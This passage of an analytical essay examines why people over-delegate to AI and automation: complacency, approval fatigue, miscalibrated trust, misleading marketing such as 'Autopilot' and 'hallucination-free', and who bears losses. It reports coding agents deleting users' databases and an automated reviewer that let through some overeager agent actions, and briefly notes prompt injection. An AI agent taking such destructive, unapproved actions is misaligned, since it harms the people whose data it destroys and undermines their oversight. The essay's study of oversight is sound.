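Companies sometimes describe such failures in ways that obscure whether the cause was poor approval or excessive access. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's cloud business had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Amazon called it "user error", which could include giving the agent too much freedom. Nolan does not report what Kiro had permission to do or whether anyone approved the changes, so the outage can't be attributed to either cause.

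Limiting access works even when the user is inattentive. A token that can manage only web addresses cannot delete a database, even if someone carelessly clicks "approve". Limiting access also offers some protection against prompt injection, which worries Simon Willison more than accidents do. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but he doubts that it could stop every malicious software package. He wants to find a practical way to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm if an attacker took control of the agent.

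## Why people stop checking

The driver who died at Mountain View corrected Autopilot's steering on Monday and missed the same error on Friday. Grigorev stopped one bad Terraform run and let a worse one through later the same evening. Both men had recently noticed a problem and handled it carefully, so neither ignorance nor a reckless temperament explains much. Psychologists and engineers have studied such lapses in pilots and plant operators for decades, and some of their explanations also apply to people using language models.

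### Watching a system that usually works

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people are doing several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, people become complacent because they have to divide limited attention, even if they don't believe the software is perfect. The competing task at Mountain View was a game, and for a developer it may be a second coding agent.

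*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes two ways people can fail to catch an automated system's mistake. "Automation bias" may lead them to follow bad advice, and complacency may lead them to miss a problem the system didn't flag. For example, a lawyer might file a case that an AI invented, or a driver who relies on the car to notice a truck might miss it when the car gives no warning.

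People neglect the software when they have other work, but even without other work they gradually stop noticing what it does. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) concludes from Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping watch is harder still when errors are rarer. If a car made one dangerous error every 500 hours on average, a driver who commuted for an hour a day would typically go well over a year between errors.

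Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment. She mainly argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching for failures, which people do badly. Managers can demand proof of attention, such as a log, but she notes that operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A hand on a steering wheel or a click on "approve" is no better proof of attention.

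Bainbridge also explains why a person who does notice a problem may handle it badly. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who has not been running the plant lacks a current picture of it. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who returns to an agent after an hour and finds a request waiting has to decide without that preparation. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Language models often fail in ways that are hard to notice, such as inventing a citation that looks like a real one.

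Lisanne Bainbridge's remedies include alarms, even "alarms on alarms", and regular practice. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

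But not every operator relaxes. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Trust that doesn't match reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People tend to rely on a system too much when their trust is too high and too little when it is too low. Some people abandon software after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion.

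Trust can be well calibrated on average and still lead people to check the wrong things. Lee and See also ask whether trust changes appreciably when the system's performance does ("resolution") and whether it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system ("specificity"). Suppose an AI legal assistant is right 99.9% of the time when it summarises a document and 95% of the time when it cites a case. A lawyer who uses it equally for both, and expects it to be right about 97% of the time, is well calibrated on average. But the lawyer will check the summaries too much and the citations too little, and so risk being punished by a judge for a false citation.

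Trust can also form without direct experience. In research that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to alarms after false ones, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the slowdown. Familiarity raises trust too. In one study, pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. This may be because the pilots knew more about what automation could do, but the finding gives no reason to expect that experience alone makes people warier.

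### Why personal experience misleads

Users who pay close attention to their own results can still draw the wrong conclusion, because serious failures are often too rare for one person to see. If a system fails once in 500 uses, and failures are independent, the chance of 100 uses without a failure is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

Suppose a system fails on average once in every 500 uses, and 1,000 people use it 100 times each. About 819 of them (82%) will see no failures. If they all stop checking and use it another 100 times each, they will let about 164 failures through. A new user who asks around will mostly hear that the system works perfectly.

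A clean run also rules out less than people may think. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. After 100 clean uses the bound is about 3%, which is 15 times the true rate in this example. Establishing that the system fails no more than once in 500 uses would take about 1,500 clean uses in a row. The audit of 352 drafts in Lijo's model is based on the same calculation.

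Experience is still evidence of a system's reliability. Suppose a user starts out thinking the system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.2% or 3%. A run of 100 uses without a failure is about 17 times as likely with the better system, so after such a run the user should be about 94% sure of having it. Some relaxation is then reasonable. But the remaining 6% chance of having the worse system still accounts for almost half of the failures the user should expect, because that system fails 15 times as often.

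The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the tasks stay the same. A system that has handled 100 routine requests may do much worse on an unusual one. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that something like this can happen within a single legal brief. The researchers modelled one simplified "attention head", the part of a language model that weighs earlier text when choosing what comes next. Given a prompt with an unsettled legal question, the model produced six units of correct legal analysis and then switched to fabrication. A lawyer who spot-checked the opening paragraphs would have relaxed just before the fabrication began. This is weak evidence about real systems, because the researchers chose the numbers that represent correct and false content, and no lawyers took part. But if errors do cluster in the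 later or harder parts of a brief, a first page without errors is a poor guide to the rest.

### Experiments with language models

The older research mostly concerns people who supervise a machine for long periods. With language models, people may skip the checking from the start. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The experiments used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. One group worked alone, while the other could consult a chatbot as often as they liked (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants did not know that the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

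When the chatbot was wrong, participants' accuracy fell to about 31%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*. Participants who trusted AI more followed faulty advice more often, while those who enjoy thinking hard or scored higher on fluid intelligence resisted it better. Shaw and Nave call accepting AI answers uncritically "cognitive surrender".

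As in the army laboratory's experiment with hidden soldiers, errors made by following wrong advice don't by themselves show bad judgement. More troublingly, access to the chatbot made participants surer of their answers even when its advice was wrong, and people who are sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with the help of a language model. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in the model's answers and measured overreliance by how much of it appeared in participants' submissions. Participants had a search engine on the same screen. The experiment had 77 participants, according to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those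 who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and did not first try to understand the task. Some hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway, so doubt did not always lead them to check. The experiment's time limit may explain part of this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Saving effort can be rational if the errors do little harm. A favourable attitude is a worse reason to leave suggestions uncorrected, because it does not make them more accurate. The review adds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable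 for the result.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Anthropic says that Claude Code users stop paying close attention to what they approve as approval prompts accumulate. The company calls this approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey study of developers, cites earlier research, mostly from outside software development, in which people also paid less attention to warnings as the warnings were repeated.

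The figure that people quote for approval fatigue is that users accept 93% of prompts. On its own it proves nothing. Call a request sound if a careful user would approve it. The acceptance rate is then

*A* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

where *s* is the share of requests that are sound, *h* is the share of sound requests that users accept, and *m* is the share of unsound requests that they accept. If 93% of requests are sound, a user who judges every one correctly will accept 93%. So will a user who reads nothing and refuses 7% at random, but that user lets through 93% of the unsound requests. If 99% of requests are sound, an acceptance rate of 93% would mean that users refuse too many. Anthropic gives *A* but not *s*, *h* or *m*.

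Researchers could measure *m* directly by slipping requests they know to be harmful into ordinary coding sessions, on disposable copies of projects, and recording the share that users approve. Careful users would refuse nearly all of them, however many prompts they had already answered. If fatigue is the problem, users would approve more of them as they answered more prompts. Randomly assigning users to see few or many prompts would rule out that heavy users were careless from the start. The planted requests would have to be rare, because a user who saw one every ten minutes would become unusually alert. With one planted request each, 1,000 users would be enough to estimate *m* to within about three percentage points.

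Anthropic has run a comparable test on the automated reviewer that can replace the prompts. The reviewer let through 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in its test set, though with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who have turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. Without a figure for human reviewers, it is impossible to say how many users are that careful, but at least some are, because some of the 52 actions entered the test set after an employee refused them.

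Even an attentive user can approve something harmful if the prompt does not explain what the action will do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the user had auto-approved the actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). The researchers think users auto-approve because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The study collected only reports of mishandled files, so its counts can't show how often auto-approval leads to harm.

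*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, so that people can save their attention for actions they can't undo.

### Caution that wears away

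Complacency supports the premise that many people hand over too much despite warnings, but it does not imply that they are rash. An ignorant user never knew the risk, while a reckless user knowingly accepted it from the start. A complacent user knew the risk and checked for a while, then gradually stopped, and might still describe the risk accurately if asked. Clearer information would help the ignorant user but would do little for the complacent one. Warnings can become routine, as they apparently did for the Williston driver, who kept touching the wheel just long enough to reset them.

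If people become less cautious as they use an agent, surveys of people who have never used one will overstate how careful they would be after a month of good results. Evidence that AI users become less careful over the long term is still thin. The experiments with language models cover only single sessions, and Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve more could partly be because people who are more willing to auto-approve are more likely to become heavy users.

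A better system can also justify less checking. Suppose a system makes a harmful error in one task in 50, and the user's check catches 95% of these errors, so one task in 1,000 ends in an uncaught error. The developer then cuts the error rate to one in 500, and the user stops checking. Now one task in 500 ends in an uncaught error, twice as many as before, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors.

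The user may still be right to stop. Each check of the improved system prevents an average loss equal to 0.19% of what an error would cost. If a check costs $5, it is worth making only when an error would cost more than about $2,600. If rare errors make the user less vigilant, so that a check catches only half of them, the threshold rises to $5,000. The user should probably stop checking a private script. Checks on a production database are still worthwhile, but as the user catches fewer errors, there is more reason to add protection that does not depend on attention, such as a separate backup.

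Comparing how closely people check low-stakes and high-stakes tasks is therefore one way to tell sensible relaxation from complacency. People who apply the checking test as a system improves will check low-stakes tasks less but stay strict on high-stakes ones, so the autonomy they grant will rise without exceeding what the system can reliably handle. People whose attention has lapsed will check both less, and will grant the most excessive autonomy on the tasks where an error would do the most harm.

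## Names, marketing and default settings

People may stop checking an AI system because the seller encouraged them to. If a company gives its product a misleading name, exaggerates its reliability or ships it with the checks turned off, the company is partly responsible for the over-delegation that follows. The users' behaviour is then weaker evidence of how careful they would be with accurate information. The company's role also weakens the premise that many people hand over too much despite warnings, because a warning may have little effect if the rest of the sales material contradicts it.

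### What people infer from a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey about the names of Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which the insurers' research body IIHS commissioned in 2018. Interviewers asked 2,005 drivers about two names each, picked at random from five: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura) and Driving Assistant Plus (BMW). For each name, they asked whether various things would be safe to do while using the system, without mentioning the brand or describing what the system did.

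*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other system name. Many more people also thought it would be safe to read a book, text, talk on a phone or look at the scenery with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the other systems. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap on the hands-off question.

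Fewer people thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. It tracked their gaze with a camera instead.

The survey's respondents were probably reacting to more than the word "Autopilot". Many must have connected it with Tesla even though the interviewers didn't, and few had ever driven a car with a Level 2 system. Names seem to matter less to people who use these systems regularly. In the later IIHS survey of owners, Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, while few ProPILOT users were comfortable doing so, despite the "pilot" in the name. That difference probably has more to do with what each car lets its driver do than with what the system is called.

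An experiment with 90 drivers gives better evidence about behaviour. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), from the AAA Foundation, a road-safety research group, describes training people who had never driven a Level 2 car. Half learned about "AutonoDrive", in material that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, and half learned about "DriveAssist", in material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to the same system, Super Cruise. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary says that the researchers assigned the training at random.

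The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, even though both sets of materials had explicitly said it would not. Participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. That isn't necessarily misuse, since Super Cruise is designed for hands-free driving. More worryingly, they were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. Many of the differences in belief between the groups remained after the drive, and some had grown.

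The researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that people can read an accurate warning and end up believing the opposite if the surrounding material is enthusiastic enough.

Better instructions clear up only some of drivers' confusion. In another study described by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard display, half of them after a short lesson on its icons. Many in the trained group could recognise when lane centering was inactive, but they often couldn't explain why. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect.

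### The California ruling on Autopilot

On 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department also objected to a 2021 statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The cars could not drive themselves at the time, and the department said they still couldn't.

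According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge, Juliet Cox, thought a reasonable person could take "Autopilot" to mean that the car did not need their constant attention, though she did not find the name unambiguously false. She found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

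More broadly, Tesla argued that its customers knew the limits. It said in a post that "not one single customer" had come forward to complain (Liedtke, *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*). In a later court filing, it wrote that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it did not make the car autonomous (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026).

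In 2016, when German regulators objected to the name Autopilot, Tesla commissioned a survey of its German owners. Fortune (2016) reports that 98% said they understood that the driver must maintain control at all times. But a driver can accept that he is responsible for the car and still not know which hazards it will miss. The driver who died at Williston may have assumed that his car would brake for a truck.

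There is also evidence against it. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* claims that a poll by Tesla's own expert found roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject, but if the figure is right, the names confused a large minority of buyers, though not most.

Cox had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales. Tesla ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid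 DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would be no suspension. Tesla had sued four days earlier to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused.

The judge and the department concluded that the marketing was misleading, but the ruling does not establish how many drivers watched the road less because of it. That would be hard to find out, since different buyers saw different marketing. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims for a similar reason. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware.

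### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Sellers of legal software have made claims that are easier to test. By early 2024, LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its CoCounsel product did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and had bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. All these companies used retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database, then gives the documents it finds to a language model along with the user's question, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory.

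In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. When another grader independently scored a sample of 48, the grades matched 85% of the time.

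They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a full answer. It hallucinated in close to half of its complete answers. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, so trick questions don't explain the results.

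LexisNexis released a new version after the test and said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be hallucination-free. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, and gave them access only after they published their first results. A Thomson Reuters executive had used "hallucination" to mean only an invented case, statute or regulation. By that definition, the companies' claims were much closer to the truth, since most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided.

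Even if a tool is "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense, a lawyer still has to read the linked case to find out whether it supports the argument. A lawyer who takes the term to mean "correct" will skip that check.

These figures are for products from the spring of 2024, the period of many of the early court cases, and current versions may be much better. But marketing of this kind can account for only a minority of those cases. Pfefferkorn looked at 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers' filings contained errors attributed to AI. Only 34 identified the tool, of which 18 involved ChatGPT, six a Westlaw tool, three a Lexis tool and one CoCounsel. Even if the sellers' promises misled every lawyer who used the legal products, that would explain at most ten of the 34.

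### Tesla's safety comparisons

A company can also mislead people with statistics. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is far safer than a human driver. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), relies heavily on a Reuters investigation. According to the letter, Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using the software "10x safer", and Elon Musk showed a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes.

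The senators object that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars when an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. If, hypothetically, twice as many crashes ended in a tow as in an airbag deployment, a fleet of average safety would appear to crash half as often as average. Federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, so Tesla could have used the same measure for both. It also compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average and lack many safety features. Some severe crashes may be missing from Tesla's data because they destroyed the equipment that reports them. Tesla's safety report acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect its data.

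They also object that Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the software was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. This objection is weaker because a 30-second window is long enough to include crashes that the software did not cause.

Tesla's comparison does not establish that Full Self-Driving is safer than a human driver, though none of this shows that it is less safe. Even a perfect comparison would not justify looking away from the road. Tesla requires drivers to supervise the software, so its crash rate is for the software together with a person who sometimes corrects it. If drivers prevented nine out of every ten crashes the software would otherwise have had, the software alone would crash ten times as often as the published figure. A driver who reads "10x safer" as a description of the software will badly underestimate *p* in the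 checking test.

NHTSA has raised a similar concern about what Tesla and its representatives say in public. One of its examples is an August 2025 statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

### What the software does unless someone changes it

Names and claims affect what people believe about a system. Default settings can affect how much autonomy the system has even if nobody has a false belief about it, because many people never change them. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees could opt in before the change and opt out after it, so they had the same choices throughout. But 86% of those hired after the change took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before.

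The same arithmetic applies to coding agents as to retirement plans. If 1,000 developers use an agent, 200 might always insist on approving its actions, 200 might always turn approvals off, and 600 might leave the setting alone. Then 800 would use approval prompts if they were on by default, but only 200 would if they were off, so the same developers could look cautious or reckless depending on the default.

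How much we can learn about users from a setting therefore depends on whether they chose it. Jason Lemkin had not removed an approval step before Replit's agent deleted his database, and PocketOS had not knowingly chosen such a powerful access token. But a Claude Code user who turned off the original approval prompts did choose that setting.

Users who kept Claude Code's approval prompts may have been careful, or they may never have opened the settings, so they can't all be counted as evidence that human caution limits autonomy. When Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default in August 2026, users who keep the defaults started to grant the agent more autonomy without becoming any less cautious. The autonomy they grant is limited mostly by Anthropic's caution rather than their own.

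To measure how much the default matters, a company could randomly assign new users to an agent that asks before acting or one that doesn't, then see how many switch. If some switched to the stricter setting, that would be the best evidence so far that ordinary users' caution limits the autonomy they give agents, because switching takes some effort.

### A setting with "dangerously" in its name

It is hard to blame sellers for how often people use Claude Code's option to skip all approvals. The option was never the default and its name contains the word "dangerously", but about a quarter of interactive sessions still start with permission checks bypassed.

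Some of these users presumably follow Anthropic's advice and use the option only in an isolated environment. The quarter is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions in which people ignore the warning, and the real share could be far lower.

The name is also vague about the danger. A developer who reads "dangerously" doesn't learn how often agents delete things by mistake, or that a stray access token on the laptop could give an agent access to a company's live database. The warning also loses its effect quickly, because a developer can save the command as a shortcut and never read the word again. A developer who has run the command 200 times without an accident may reasonably conclude that the word is there for legal reasons.

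The product may also have pushed people towards the option. For a long time, the obvious alternative was to answer prompt after prompt, so someone who turned the prompts off may have been avoiding tedium rather than dismissing the risk. If most people who used to bypass every check now accept the new automated reviewer, they were mainly trying to escape the prompts. It would be much better evidence that people knowingly accept the danger if they kept bypassing the reviewer, even on machines with access to valuable data.

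### What misleading information does not explain

Some cases don't count as evidence against human caution because sellers influenced what people believed. The Williston driver misunderstood Autopilot, and PocketOS misunderstood its access token. A lawyer who believed a promise of hallucination-free research had a poor reason to skip the reading, but the seller supplied it. Any of them might have acted differently with accurate information.

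Other cases are ambiguous because the same company gave the user both a promise and a warning. The Washington, DC lawyer admitted ignoring Lexis's warning, but Lexis had also advertised hallucination-free citations. In the AutonoDrive experiment, people who had read accurate warnings still overestimated the car. A warning therefore doesn't show that somebody knowingly took a risk unless it is clear that the person understood it.

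That standard leaves only the cases in which people had seen the system fail for themselves. These include the Mountain View driver, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, the Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to correct its own invented quotations, and Alexey Grigorev. Sales material may have made some of them more trusting in general, but it can't explain why they disregarded what they had just seen. These cases support the premise about warnings but are too few to show how common such behaviour is.

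The naming survey supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In it, 48% of respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with a system called "Autopilot". Using one of the other, less suggestive names would apparently have lowered that share by at least 15 percentage points, but up to 33% would still have thought it was safe.

Tesla's defence is a problem for the view that human caution limits autonomy. If every buyer saw clear and repeated warnings, then the drivers who stopped watching the road did so despite being warned. If the names and claims drowned out the warnings, those drivers are weaker evidence of recklessness, but ordinary marketing was still enough to overcome their caution. Sellers often stand to gain from making a product sound more capable than it is. Regulators can make them stop, as California did with "Autopilot", but then the caution that matters is the regulator's,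 and in California it came more than four years after the advertising in question began.

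## Who pays when the system fails

A user can know exactly how unreliable an AI system is and still not check its work, because most of the harm from its mistakes will fall on other people. If this explains much of why people give AI systems too much autonomy, we would expect them to check less when the losses fall on clients, customers or strangers than when they fall on themselves.

### Private and shared losses

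The *L* in the checking test is the loss to everyone affected, which is the user's own loss, *U*, plus everyone else's, *E*. The check is worth making when *p* × *d* × (*U* + *E*) > *c*, but a selfish user who understands the risk will make it only when *p* × *d* × *U* > *c*.

The lawyer's AI-drafted brief has 20 citations and a 33% chance of containing a fabrication. Suppose a fabrication that reaches the court costs somebody $5,000 whether or not the court notices it, and courts notice one in ten. When the court notices, the lawyer pays the whole $5,000. Otherwise the opposing side pays, perhaps by losing an argument it should have won.

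| Check | Cost | Expected loss prevented for everyone | Expected loss prevented for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation in a database | $40 | $1,410 | $141 |
| Look up and read every case | $300 | $1,580 | $158 |

A lawyer who checks nothing instead of reading every case saves $300 and takes on $158 of expected loss, for a net gain of $142. The opposing side's expected loss rises by about $1,420.

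But even a selfish lawyer should spend $40 to look up the cases, because the lookup pays for itself as long as courts notice at least one fabrication in 35. Costs that fall on other people can therefore explain why a lawyer looks up the cases without reading them. They don't explain well why a lawyer would file a brief full of cases that don't exist, unless the lawyer thought that courts almost never notice or that the software almost never invents anything.

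An observer can't tell from a single decision which mistake or motive produced it. A user who bears a tenth of the loss will skip the same checks as one who bears all of it but underestimates the error rate *p* tenfold. Telling users the true error rate should change only the second user's behaviour, while making them bear the whole loss should mainly change the first's.

### Fines, fees and lost cases

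Fines for invented citations are often modest. In the cases already described, a Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000, the lawyers in *Mata* and their firm paid $5,000, and a California lawyer paid $10,000. These cases aren't a representative sample, so they don't establish what a typical fine is.

The costs to other people can be much larger. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who reported the errors asked for more than eight times the fine in *Mata* to cover fees and costs. The offending lawyer had to pay most of it, but his client still lost the case by default judgment. An award of fees makes the lawyer bear more of the harm than a fine does, because a fine paid to the court leaves the opponent with its own bill. Neither gives the court back its time, and Bloomberg Government reports complaints from judges that false citations distract them from the merits of their cases.

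*Flycatcher* was unusually bad, so most opponents presumably spend less. The case also fits the hypothesis badly, because by his third filing the lawyer was already facing sanctions and stood to lose a great deal himself. People who represent themselves bear most of the loss if their cases fail, yet they account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database, which suggests that they misjudge the risk.

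Sharing a case can weaken each lawyer's reason to check. In the example above, if three lawyers expect to split a penalty equally, reading every case saves each of them only about $53. Each may also assume that a colleague has done the reading. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes this "diffusion of responsibility", in which people who share a task unconsciously leave responsibility for it to their co-workers. It can also happen when people share a task with an automatic system.

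Courts sometimes sanction only some of the lawyers responsible for a brief. According to Keckley (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in November 2026 that three lawyers had violated professional rules over a brief containing invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him seems fair if he had little time to check. But if lawyers came to expect such leniency, local counsel would have less reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier. In *Mata*, by contrast, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm together.

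### Owners who lost their own data

A developer who lets a coding agent run unchecked on a personal laptop bears nearly all the loss if the agent deletes something. If the agent deletes a database on an employer's server, the company bears the loss, and the developer may only be reprimanded. If the hypothesis is right, developers will let agents run unchecked more often on an employer's server than on their own laptops, provided the tasks and the value of the data are similar. Anthropic's figures on skipped approvals can't be used to test this, because they don't include whose data was at stake.

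The best-documented losses don't fit the prediction. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane were all running their own organisations, and each stood to lose a lot. Other people were exposed too, including Grigorev's students and the car-rental companies that used Crane's software, but none of the three could expect an employer to bear the losses for them. This is weak evidence, because employees, unlike founders, usually aren't free to publish an account of a disaster.

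Contracts also affect who pays. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer at a multiple of the fees. If a customer pays $200 a month for an agent and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the vendor owes at most $2,400 when the agent destroys a database worth $20,000. The customer bears at least $17,600, even if the product was badly designed. Such a cap gives the customer more reason to check the agent's work and the vendor less reason to restrict what the agent can do. If the customer's contracts with its own clients have a similar cap, much of the loss may fall on people who never chose to use an agent.

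Insurance reduces the incentive to take precautions. Without it, a separate setup at $10 a month was worthwhile for Grigorev if it prevented more than one $20,000 loss every 2,000 months. If a policy paid everything above a $1,000 deductible, the setup would have to prevent more than one loss every 100 months to be worthwhile for him. An exclusion for damage done by AI would leave him liable for the full $20,000 again, but it would make him more careful only if he knew about it. An insurer could also require a separate backup as a condition of cover, in which case the caution would come from the insurer.

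### Drivers who risk their own lives

Driving is the main counterexample. The drivers in the Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes died, so the expectation that others would bear the harm can hardly explain why they stopped watching. Drivers do impose some of the risk on others, as in the Fairfield crash, where the driver was unhurt but two police officers were seriously injured. But a driver who falls asleep at highway speed cannot know that he will escape injury if he crashes.

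Misjudging the risk explains more. Suppose, as before, that an hour of watching the road costs a driver $50, and that he would bear the full $10 million cost of a fatal crash. If he believes the car would crash only once in a million unwatched hours, an hour of watching seems to save him just $10, so he won't bother, even though he fully values his own life.

This can't be the whole explanation either, because the Mountain View driver knew of the danger and bore the loss himself, but his attention still lapsed.

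### Benavides v. Tesla

In the best-known trial over a driver who relied on Autopilot, the victims were outside the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

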